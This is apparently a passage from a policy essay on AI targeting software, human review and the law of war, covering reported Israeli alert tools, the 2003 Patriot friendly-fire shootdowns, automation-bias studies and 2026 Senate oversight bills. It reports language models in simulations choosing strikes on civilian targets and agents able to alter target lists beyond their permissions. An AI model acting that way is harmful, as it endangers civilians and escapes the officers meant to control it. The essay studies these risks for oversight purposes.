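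Delay also makes information less reliable. Attackers verify a target when they plan or decide on the attack, but Quéguiner adds that they must update their information if time then passes. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its manual also requires feasible precautions and forbids excessive harm, as quoted in Just Security. The manual's 2023 version, as quoted in Lawfare, lets attackers decide in good faith whether something is a military objective from the "information available at the time". This protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it should not excuse ignoring several hours of newer information.

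The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies at every level, including the crew. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft had already attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia several times when planners began to doubt that it was military. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off the attacks when its crew reported civilian vehicles among the military ones. In another case from that war, a pilot had already released a guided weapon at a radar when he noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into a wood.

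Crews cannot always judge proportionality, because the value of one strike may depend on the rest of the operation. A tank driver ordered to destroy a bridge may not know how much the bridge matters. But Quéguiner argues that a driver who sees a crowd of fleeing civilians sheltering under it must at least suspend the attack and let them leave, or ask for the order to be confirmed.

### A two-hour delay

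Suppose the strike cell's officer approves an attack on a supply dump any time between 04:00 and 08:00, with a limit of two expected civilian casualties. The staff's estimate assumes an attack at 05:00. Cloud covers the dump, so the drone's software waits until 07:00, when its camera-guided bomb is more likely to hit. Three groups of civilians may be within range of the blast.

| Civilians near the dump | Number | Chance that each is there at 05:00 | Expected number at 05:00 | Chance that each is there at 07:00 | Expected number at 07:00 |
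|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at a workshop | 20 | 5% | 1 | 90% | 18 |
| Residents of a farmhouse | 4 | 100% | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Passengers at a bus stop | 10 | 0% | 0 | 50% | 5 |
| All civilians | 34 | | 5 | | 25 |

If the bomb would kill or injure one in ten of the people present, the delay raises the expected casualties from 0.5 to 2.5. The attack now exceeds the officer's limit, although it is still inside the approved time window. Unless somebody recalculates the estimate, the file will still show the figure for 05:00.

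The military advantage may shrink during the same two hours. Suppose ten loaded ammunition trucks are at the dump at 05:00 and eight leave at 06:00. An attack at 07:00 would destroy two trucks instead of ten, with five times the expected casualties. If the officer had set the limit at three casualties, software that checked only the limit would still carry out the later attack. A lawyer could reasonably find the 05:00 attack proportionate and the 07:00 attack excessive.

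The drone remains semi-autonomous throughout because a person selected the dump. But the software shifted most of the danger from a sleeping family to a workshop full of people by waiting for a clear view.

Who has a chance to notice that workers have arrived depends on what the software does. If it only recommends 07:00, the officer can ask for a new estimate. If it reschedules several drones at once, the officer may see a list of revised times without an explanation of why they matter. If it releases the bomb by itself while nobody is watching, the workers' arrival does not "become apparent" to anyone, so the duty to cancel has little practical effect.

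The officer could close the window at 05:30, or the staff could prepare an estimate for each hour. Software might time some attacks better than a person could, for example by waiting until a bus has driven off and a camera shows an empty road. The software would need reliable sensors and an instruction to put civilians' safety before a better shot.

### "Where's Daddy?"

The best-known real case of software being used to time attacks comes from Gaza. In +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham reported on a program called "Where's Daddy?". Israeli intelligence officers told him that this and similar programs tracked thousands of people marked as targets and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his home. The officer then marked the house for bombing.

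Officers, not the program, chose which names to enter, and many of the names came from Lavender, the system that scored Gaza's residents to identify suspected militants. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

According to Abraham's sources, other software estimated how many civilians were in each house. It took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's people who had supposedly left. If half had gone, a house with ten residents was counted as having five. To save time, staff did not watch the houses to check. One officer said that the army allowed up to 15 civilian deaths per junior target in the first week and then lowered the limit to five, which made attacks difficult "because if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it". The army later raised the limit again. The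 limit made it harder to act on the alert, because a man is most likely to be at home when his family is there too.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Human Rights Watch (2024) established that the Israeli military uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but could not confirm its other technical details. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) reports that the organization could not document when or where forces used the tool, or what other intelligence they combined with it, and that the military had not answered its questions. Fortune (2024) could not verify the accounts of Abraham's anonymous sources. Abraham cites United Nations figures that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half, belonged to 1,340 families. These figures are consistent with a pattern of attacks on homes but do not establish how many of those attacks began with an alert.

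The IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. In a longer account, the IDF (2024) says its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected advantage and civilian harm for each strike. Abraham's sources contradict this, describing fixed limits that applied to all junior targets. In the account, which it updated in October 2026, the IDF defends Gospel and Lavender at length but does not mention "Where's Daddy?"

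Even if every allegation is true, the program was not an autonomous weapon, because a person received the alert and others carried out the attack. Human Rights Watch agrees. But the alert could greatly affect who died. One officer gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. An attack on the same man alone on an empty road might have killed no civilians. The difference in civilian deaths would come entirely from the condition that triggered the alert.

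People chose that condition, so it would be wrong to blame the software alone for the resulting harm. Abraham's sources said the army attacked men at home partly because its surveillance systems could easily link each person to a house. The law does not forbid attacking a military commander at home, as Human Rights Watch accepts, but the attackers must still weigh the harm to everyone else in the building. A Lieber Institute article argues that setting up a system to facilitate bombing family homes may be inconsistent with distinction, proportionality and precaution.

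The alert could also be out of date by the time of the attack. One source described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., the man had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. On Quéguiner's reading of the law, the attackers had a duty to check again during those seven hours. An automatic release at 8 p.m. would have avoided that mistake, but it would have removed any chance for a person to ask who else was inside.

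Such an automatic release might still count as semi-autonomous under the US directive, since an officer would have selected the man by name. But a phone's location is not a reliable guide to where its owner is. An officer quoted in the AI Incident Database's copy of the investigation said that targets often gave their phones to a son or an older brother, who was then bombed at home. In US terms, that would be an unintended engagement. In Iraq in 2003, US forces located enemy leaders partly by tracing satellite phones, and critics also questioned who was holding them.

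### Why missile defence is different

Air defence crews have long let machines decide when to fire. In its auto-fire mode, the Patriot system chooses both the target and the moment to fire, which makes it more autonomous than a bomb set to strike when a named man comes home. Yet US policy exempts many supervised defences of this kind from senior review.

The exemption covers defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", in which missiles arrive too fast, or too many at once, for people to handle each one. The enemy sets the deadline by launching, and a crew that waits for better information may lose its only chance to intercept, which would endanger the people it is defending. An attacker targeting a supply dump can usually wait until the next day, and Quéguiner's rule is that an attacker in doubt should obtain more information first.

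The choice of moment also makes less difference to civilians in missile defence. An interceptor that fires ten seconds later may drop its debris somewhere else, but a workshop won't fill with people in that time. The commander can judge the likely harm when switching the system on, and that judgment should hold whenever the system might fire. The officer in the supply dump case could not assume this, because the window lasted four hours.

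The target is also easier to recognise, because a ballistic missile's speed and path distinguish it from most other things in the sky. Recognition can still fail, as it did when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. A ballistic missile also carries no crew. The exemption is limited to equipment, so it would not cover a weapon that waits to strike a person. Article 57 still binds defenders, because the protocol defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence".

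A mobile launcher about to fire leaves the strike cell as little time as an incoming missile would, so there is a good case for letting software choose the moment. But if the launcher is parked beside a market, the number of civilians in danger may change from one minute to the next. Quéguiner accepts that attackers may use faster procedures and preset criteria against such targets, as long as these procedures and criteria still allow practical precautions. In Iraq in 2003, estimates of civilian harm usually worked well for planned strikes, but Human Rights Watch found that attacks on suddenly emerging targets often went ahead without precise enough estimates.

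## When does a person's approval amount to control?

Under most definitions, a weapon does not count as autonomous if an officer approves each attack, no matter how little the officer knows about it. Whether that approval gives the officer any control depends on the conditions the officer works under.

### What a real decision needs

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a person who only signs off at the end of an automated process may be "ornamental", making the process look controlled without affecting its decisions. Writers on military AI give different accounts of what would prevent this, but their conditions overlap and come to about five.

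The officer needs information that does not come from the recommendation. If the fictional strike cell's software mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher and writes a summary about "the launcher", the officer cannot discover the mistake by reading the summary, but might by watching the original drone footage. Villar adds that the information has to cover the situation at the time, because that can affect a target's legal status.

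The officer also needs enough time to use that information and enough competence to know what to look for. Nadibaidze describes this competence as the ability to understand and reasonably foresee a system's effects in its context. In the strike cell, that might mean knowing that the software often confuses fuel trucks with launchers at dusk.

The last two conditions concern refusal. First, an officer must be able to reject a recommendation in practice. An officer with the formal authority to do so may still feel pressure to approve if their commander criticises anyone with a low approval rate. Second, a refusal must change what happens. If the software keeps sending the rejected target to other officers until one accepts it, the first officer has only delayed the attack.

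All five conditions apply to the person at the end of the process. Bode thinks this focus draws attention away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data, and describes a "life-cycle" approach that also counts the decisions of developers, testers and trainers. Bode also prefers the term "human agency", meaning the capacity to make choices and act, because a person who works with software shares some of the thinking with it. Bode's account describes a strike cell more realistically, because the software there has shaped the options before the officer sees them. But it is harder to use as a test, since almost any system involves human choices somewhere in its life cycle.

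### Judgment and control as standards

Governments have argued mainly over two phrases. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, while many other states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". Villar describes the second as stricter, but states have not agreed on what either phrase requires.

Both phrases come from debates about weapons. According to Bode, the discussion of control at first focused mainly on the last stage of targeting, when a weapon applies force. The US phrase comes from a directive on weapon systems, which probably does not cover a program that only advises an officer.

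Planning software that cannot carry out attacks itself easily meets a demand for human control, because an officer decides whether to act on its recommendations. An officer who approves 100 attacks in an hour could have stopped any of them, but had an average of only 36 seconds to consider each. Whether this is acceptable depends on what "meaningful" human control requires.

A person can also exercise judgment without having this kind of control. A commander who studies an empty valley for a day before sending in a weapon to search it has thought much more carefully than the officer with 36 seconds, but may be unable to stop the weapon once it is on its way.

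Judgment is the more useful standard for software that only advises, because the officer's role is to judge. But the US directive does not define "appropriate", so a service could decide that 36 seconds is enough. The directive also requires only that a weapon's design *allow* people to exercise judgment. A planning program held to the same standard could comply by offering a button that opens the drone footage, even if officers never had time to press it. "Meaningful human control" at least implies that the person has a real influence on each use of force.

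For roughly 20 years, automated systems in US air defence had to operate under "positive human control" (Hawley, 2017), a standard that nobody defined. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot missile system since the late 1970s, found that the requirement made little difference to how the Army built or used such systems. Officials would declare the requirement met even when this meant little more than having somebody sit at the console.

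### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Hawley calls Patriot's manual mode "semi-automatic" because the computer identifies and ranks threats before a person authorises each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it.

The contractor adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly and civilian aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews had used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too fast for a person to manage each step. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), Army guidance had made the automatic mode the default by 2002. Meanwhile, the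 Army had reduced crews' training and used less experienced operators.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. When friendly flights so outnumber missiles, even a very low error rate is dangerous. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. In fact, two of Patriot's 11 launches brought down friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and killed three people.

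The system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about 60 seconds to decide, according to a report from The Times in the AI Incident Database. Their battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived.

Sources differ on whether anyone approved the attack on the Tornado. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified object. Hawley writes that the F-18 was shot down in automatic mode, so the confirmed attack was probably the one on the Tornado. If so, the crew met the formal requirement for a human decision but still accepted the computer's error.

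After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had crews keep launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. Electromagnetic interference then caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the reported missile and picked up the F-18 instead.

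The officer had the authority to refuse and meant to keep the decision open, but either did not know or forgot under pressure which mode the batteries were in. The strike cell's officer could make the same mistake with planning software. Clicking "accept" on a revised plan might save it for discussion in one configuration and send it to the drones in another.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned of such accidents in a 1992 paper, so he has some stake in this explanation. But Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also count the training among the causes, because it relied on rote drills instead of practice in judgment. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found fault with the system's operating philosophy,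 protocols, displays and software.

As an immediate remedy, the Air Force withdrew the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for every shot. This made another accident much less likely. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain such approval, but fortunately Iraq fired no more of them.

### Do people follow wrong advice?

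Accidents show that automation bias can kill people, but not how common the bias is. Researchers tried to measure this in two related experiments using a simple military task.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

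When given AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The result fits that conclusion, but much of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake.

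In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or under and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

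The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates rose to 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference. That is plausible, but the two groups also differed in how well they could do the task. The cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The statistical adjustment should correct for part of this difference, but not for the three years between the surveys or for other differences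 between cadets and civilians. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would suggest that distrust is a bigger problem than overreliance. This figure is probably too high. They counted anyone who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice, and they describe these rounds as ones in which the AI had contradicted the first answer. But they analysed 516 rounds for the cadets, which is nearly all of the easier rounds with AI advice. There should have been about 524 of those in total (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, since four of the nine conditions involved AI). They therefore seem to have included many people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

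The cadets in the experiment committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer in a strike cell would normally see the software's recommendation first. Officers may therefore defer to software more often than the cadets did. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, although this description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. If a supplier tells officers that its software has passed extensive tests, they may likewise check it less, even if those tests did not resemble the day's operation.

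### How often do language models propose unlawful attacks?

The burden on the reviewer also depends on how often the software is wrong. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1) in 90 simulated air conflicts. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country picked three actions from a menu of 30. The menu included 15 strikes, five each on military targets, civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations.

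Drinkall counted strikes on civilian targets, which break the rule of distinction, and strikes on dual-use targets, which may be lawful but need careful assessment.

| Model | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Simulations with at least one such strike | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third | 16.83 |
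| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth | 14.77 |

Drinkall also used records of past attacks to assign each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A model that keeps revising a plan through a long crisis might therefore begin to choose strikes expected to harm more civilians, which a test with a single question would not reveal.

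The models avoided civilian targets most of the time. With six countries each taking three actions per turn for 14 turns, random picks from the menu would have produced about 42 strikes on civilian targets in 252 actions, or one in six. LLaMA 3.1 chose such a strike about once in 73 actions and Gemini 2.5 once in 280. But recognizing that a refugee camp is not a lawful target doesn't require a subtle reading of the law. Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because about half the options on the menu were strikes, and the study has no human players for comparison.

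A later benchmark, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models on more detailed problems. It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Experts in military law wrote checklists, and three language models used them to grade the answers. Claude Opus 4.6's recommendations respected 92.0 percent of the legal constraints, GPT-5.4 Pro's 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 85.0 percent. Three models small enough to run on a laptop in the field scored between 31.0 and 38.5 percent.

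The models did much worse when their information was contradictory. Li and colleagues also graded the military quality of each decision from 0 to 1, and Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.48 when they replaced 40 percent of the tactical details with conflicting reports. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other. An officer who saw only the recommendation would not learn that the sources disagreed, which is a good reason to insist on access to the original reports.

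These scores are less precise than they look. The three grading models were also among the nine tested. In a sample of 27 scenarios, their grades matched those of human experts 85 to 93 percent of the time, so grading errors could easily account for the gaps between the leading models. The leading commercial models also refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, even though the scenarios omitted the names. The models had apparently recognised the wars and may have had information about how some of them ended, although the researchers screened for memorised cases. Companies have since released stronger models, and this study has no human comparison either.

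### People make mistakes too

In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship carried AEGIS, a naval air defence system with automatic functions much like Patriot's. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, AEGIS correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The crew, who were then fighting Iranian vessels, reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

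The Navy had taught its crews to rely on their own judgment more than on the system, but trusting the system more that day would have saved the passengers. A rule giving people more power over the system's output would not have helped, because the crew already had that power and used it wrongly.

Software can also apply the same check at any hour. A program could compare every proposed target with the no-strike list and warn the officer about a school that a tired analyst had overlooked. Li and colleagues found that models' legal violations occurred mainly because the models did not identify that a rule applied. Having the models reason step by step before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the five models that could do so, a small gain that takes little effort to achieve.

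Such evidence supports using software to raise objections more than using it to propose targets. An officer loses some time or a chance to attack if a program wrongly warns that a building is a school, but children may die if the program wrongly labels a school as a command post and the officer agrees.

Armed forces can also train people to rely on software less blindly. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the Patriot shootdowns to its training and taught crews how to question the system's identifications. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users and consistent design, so that a control means the same thing after an upgrade. Kahn and colleagues' West Point paper cites research suggesting that interfaces work best when they prompt users to verify the output. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

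Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI is that people over-rely on it, and calls the usual focus on autonomous capabilities a myth. On this view, better training would help more than a better definition of an autonomous weapon.

Hawley is less optimistic about training. People are bad at staying alert for hours while a machine works correctly, and he doubts that anyone can supervise a complex automatic system reliably. His doubts apply most directly to crews who watch a weapon and must step in when it goes wrong. An officer who approves separate recommendations must decide on each one, which should help them stay alert. But after 200 correct recommendations in a day, the officer may find it about as hard to pay attention as those crews do.

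### How many recommendations can a person review?

If software makes N recommendations an hour and m people review them, each recommendation can receive at most 3,600m/N seconds of one person's time. When the strike cell's software makes 6 recommendations an hour, its single officer has ten minutes for each. If the software revises the plan every two minutes, the officer must handle 30 an hour, with two minutes for each. A larger headquarters with 5 reviewers and 300 recommendations an hour could give each only one minute.

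The number of reviewers matters as much as the pace of the attacks. On the first day of the war with Iran, US forces struck a target every 86 seconds on average, but ten reviewers on duty around the clock could have spent more than 14 minutes on each. The public does not know how many reviewers there were. An Army corps that does with 20 people what once took 2,000 has a hundredth of the staff time per target, although most of the 2,000 probably never reviewed a target.

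The formula gives an upper limit, because recommendations may arrive in bursts and reviewers also have to answer calls and take breaks. Requiring two people to check each recommendation independently halves the time available for each check.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the task. If a commander approved a launcher as a target yesterday, 20 seconds may be enough to confirm that it is still in an empty field. That would be far too short to establish whether a stranger is a combatant, which is why the review times reported for Israel's Lavender system caused such alarm. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong.

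Neither aircraft experiment compared short reviews with long ones, so they cannot show whether two minutes is safe or whether a review needs ten. In the nine-country survey, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and worse pictures, so the effect of time alone is unclear. A simpler argument supports limiting how fast officers approve targets. If opening the folder, watching the footage and consulting a lawyer takes ten minutes, an officer who approves more than six new targets an hour must be skipping part of that review.

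As the number of recommendations grows, more errors also get past reviewers. In the first two rows of the table below, one recommendation in ten is wrong and reviewers miss one wrong recommendation in twelve, roughly the cadets' rate in the aircraft task. In the last two rows, the software is wrong one-tenth as often, but reviewers miss half of its errors. The size of that increase in the miss rate is invented for the example, but a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues gives some support for its direction. The review found that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate.

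| Recommendations per hour | Share that are wrong | Share of wrong ones that reviewers miss | Wrong attacks approved per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 12 | 6 |
| 300 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 12 | 60 |
| 30 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 3.6 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 36 |

At 30 recommendations an hour, the better software leads to fewer wrong attacks, even though reviewers stop only half of its errors, compared with eleven in twelve for the worse software. People on the ground are safer, but the officer's approval accounts for less of that safety. If the commander responds by asking for ten times as many targets, wrong attacks rise to 36 a day, six times as many as with the worse software at the slower pace.

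## Which lines could be checked in practice?

A rule on military software achieves little if nobody can find out whether a unit has broken it. To be checkable, the rule must depend on an observable fact, the unit must record that fact, and someone outside the unit must be able to inspect the record. "Officers must exercise appropriate judgment" is hard to check because nobody can observe judgment directly. "No order may reach a drone before an officer approves it" is much easier to check because the software can log when the officer approved the order and when the drone received it, and an inspector can compare the two times.

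The easiest facts to check are often not the most important ones. A log can show that an officer pressed a button before each attack, but not whether the officer looked at the target.

### Can the software reach a weapon?

Blanchard and Bruun give advice about a system's connections, authorisation and conditions of use. They meant it for policy debate, but an inspector could turn each part into a test.

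To test the connection, the inspector follows the path from the program's output to the weapon and looks for a step that only a person can perform. If the fictional strike cell's planning program has no link to the drones and the officer passes on orders by radio, the radio call is clearly that step. If the program and the drones share a network, the inspector can send an unarmed drone an order that no one has approved and see whether the drone carries it out.

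Which machine enforces the approval also matters. If the planning program both displays the "approve" button and sends the order, a fault or a changed setting could make it send the order without approval, and the drone would attack. In a safer design, the officer holds a card with a secret digital key, and the drone rejects any order that the key has not signed. The planning program cannot produce the signature, so a fault in that program cannot start an attack by itself.

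Agents make the path harder to trace, because an agent may have no permission to command drones but still be able to edit the target list that directs them. The inspector would need to know what each program available to the agent can change, and would have to check again whenever the cell added a program.

The authorisation test concerns which changes the software may make by itself, such as sending a drone a new route. Testers can try each kind of change in a simulation and see whether the software waits for the officer.

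Conditions of use are harder to check because someone can change the settings after the inspector leaves, just as a Patriot crew can switch modes. An inspection shows only how the system was set up that day. To check the rest of the year, the inspector needs a log of every settings change, stored where the cell's administrators cannot edit it.

Even a perfect connection test does not measure the quality of human review. Israel's Lavender system would pass because a person approved each attack, according to anonymous officers, who said the checks took 20 seconds.

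### Limits on targets, area, time and number

The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states limit the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, along with the duration, area and scale of its use. It also recommended using such weapons only where no civilians are present. Most of these limits can be written as numbers. The strike cell might let a drone attack one column of launchers at most twice, within half an hour and inside a valley of 20 square kilometres. The drone's position log would show whether it left the valley or stayed too long, and a count of its remaining munitions would show how often it fired.

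The type of target is harder to check. If the software mistakes a truck for a launcher, its log will list a launcher, so investigators need the images from just before the attack to find the mistake. A loitering munition destroys itself when it hits, so it would have to transmit those images before impact.

Tight limits also reduce the damage from such mistakes. Suppose there is one civilian truck for every 10 square kilometres, and the software mistakes one truck in 100 for a launcher. In the valley, a drone would encounter 2 trucks and make 0.02 mistaken attacks on average. A group of drones searching a province of 5,000 square kilometres for a week, with different trucks on the roads each day, would encounter 3,500 trucks and make 35 mistaken attacks on average, if they had enough munitions. A limit of two attacks would cap the harm even if the true error rate were much higher than estimated.

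An inspector can verify that a unit kept to its limits, but the unit may have set them too loosely. The week-long search of a province could pass an inspection, because the Pentagon's directive sets no maximum time or area.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed a stricter version in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. The bill would restrict the systems it covers to a designated time, area and set of potential targets unless a human explicitly authorised expanding these limits. A "designated commander" would have to carry out an independent review before a system used force against a previously unauthorised target or "materially" expanded its target set or area.

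An inspector could check for the new authorisation, although people could disagree about whether an expansion was material. The choice of commander is a bigger problem. Schiff defines the commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. Read literally, the definition could mean a general responsible for a whole region, who would have little time to study a launcher in one valley. The strike cell's officer would be a better choice, if that officer has engagement authority.

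For a program that only ranks files, a cell could limit the number of recommendations per hour for each reviewer on duty. This would be as easy to check as limits on area and duration, which mean little for such a program.

### What the Senate bills would put on record

The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote detailed checks into section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), its draft of the annual defence act for 2027. The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Section 1647 applies to autonomous weapons and, with some exemptions, to any "artificial intelligence capability" the Pentagon uses, so it could cover planning software that the Pentagon's directive probably leaves out.

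The systems it covers would have to:

- let operators supervise the weapon during a mission;
- let commanders or operators intervene or stop the use of force at every stage;
- allow manual control if an enemy jams or deceives the system;
- give operators enough information about its status and "decision logic" to understand and control it;
- keep records of target-selection data, decision logic and operators' actions that are good enough for a review after an attack.

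All of these duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The first three also apply only "when appropriate given system design", so the makers of a drone that hunts for targets without a radio link could argue that its design rules out supervision. The duty to keep records is subject only to the first qualification, which makes it one of the firmer parts of the text.

Several of the duties refer to "the weapon system", and it is unclear what they would require of a program that only ranks files. The record-keeping duty fits such a program well, because the program's inputs and outputs are already digital.

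The bill also tries to explain "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the Pentagon has never defined. It sets two levels for weapons, depending on whether a failure would pose little risk to human life or a moderate to high risk. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would also ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". An inspector trying to enforce that ban would not know what to look for, because the two levels describe how dangerous the system is rather than what the person has to do.

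For an AI capability that is not a weapon, the higher level covers software that uses protected personal or health data, or whose failure would severely affect its mission. Danger to civilians is not a listed criterion. A program that labels a school bus as a launcher has arguably failed in its mission, but an official would have to argue this for the higher level to apply.

One requirement could make the connection test harder. Before development starts, officials would have to verify that a design "can accommodate varying levels of human oversight without requiring redesign". This is useful to commanders, who could keep a drone under close control near a town and give it more freedom at sea. But it encourages designers to make the officer's approval a setting that someone can switch off.

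The committee's draft assigns much of the testing to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress accepted that cut, the office would have far fewer people to test more systems. The draft would also create a central incident repository covering failures and near misses, which Breaking Defense (2026) lists among the draft's main AI provisions.

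One attack in the 2026 war with Iran shows why records matter. A missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) mentions speculation that Anthropic's Claude was involved. It also cites the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who put more of the blame on the Maven system and the officials behind it. Baker argued that Maven had relied on old information, because by 2016 the school was no longer part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. A log of which program proposed the target, the date of the information it used and who checked the proposal would help to settle the matter.

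A language model's "decision logic" is harder to record, because its explanations may be wrong. It is more useful to save the exact version of the model, the question, the documents the model received and the full answer. Testers could then run the same case many times, change one document at a time and see which changes alter the recommendation.

### How the other Senate bills differ

According to the Arms Control Association, the committee mostly followed a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons but took substantial parts from one that Senator Mark Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's Senate version is the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Three other Democratic senators, Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand, also introduced proposals. Gillibrand's is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*.

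| Proposal | Does it cover software that only recommends targets? | Who checks before use? | Distinctive record or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee draft, section 1647 | Probably, as an "artificial intelligence capability" | Senior Pentagon officials, before development and before fielding | Target-selection data, decision logic and operators' actions |
| Kelly and Subramanyam | Yes for design rules and incident reports; no for certification | The test director, for weapons that can attack without supervision | Reports of wrong target choices, even if no attack followed |
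| Schiff | Only if it belongs to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon | Three senior officials, before development and before fielding, with exemptions | Tests of new or changed operating modes |
| Gillibrand | Yes, by name | An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior, in writing | Logs for audit; notice to Congress, normally 15 days before first use |

The incident reports required by Kelly's bill would be especially useful for planning software. Units would have to report cases in which a weapon or an AI capability selected a target against the commander's intent, even if no attack followed. A case in which the strike cell's officer rejected a fuel truck that the software had labelled as a launcher should count. Enough such reports would show how often the software is wrong and what kinds of mistake it makes. Kelly wanted the Pentagon to copy aviation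 safety reporting where practicable and to let operators report concerns without fear of reprisal. The bill would also require testers to repeat their work after any significant software update.

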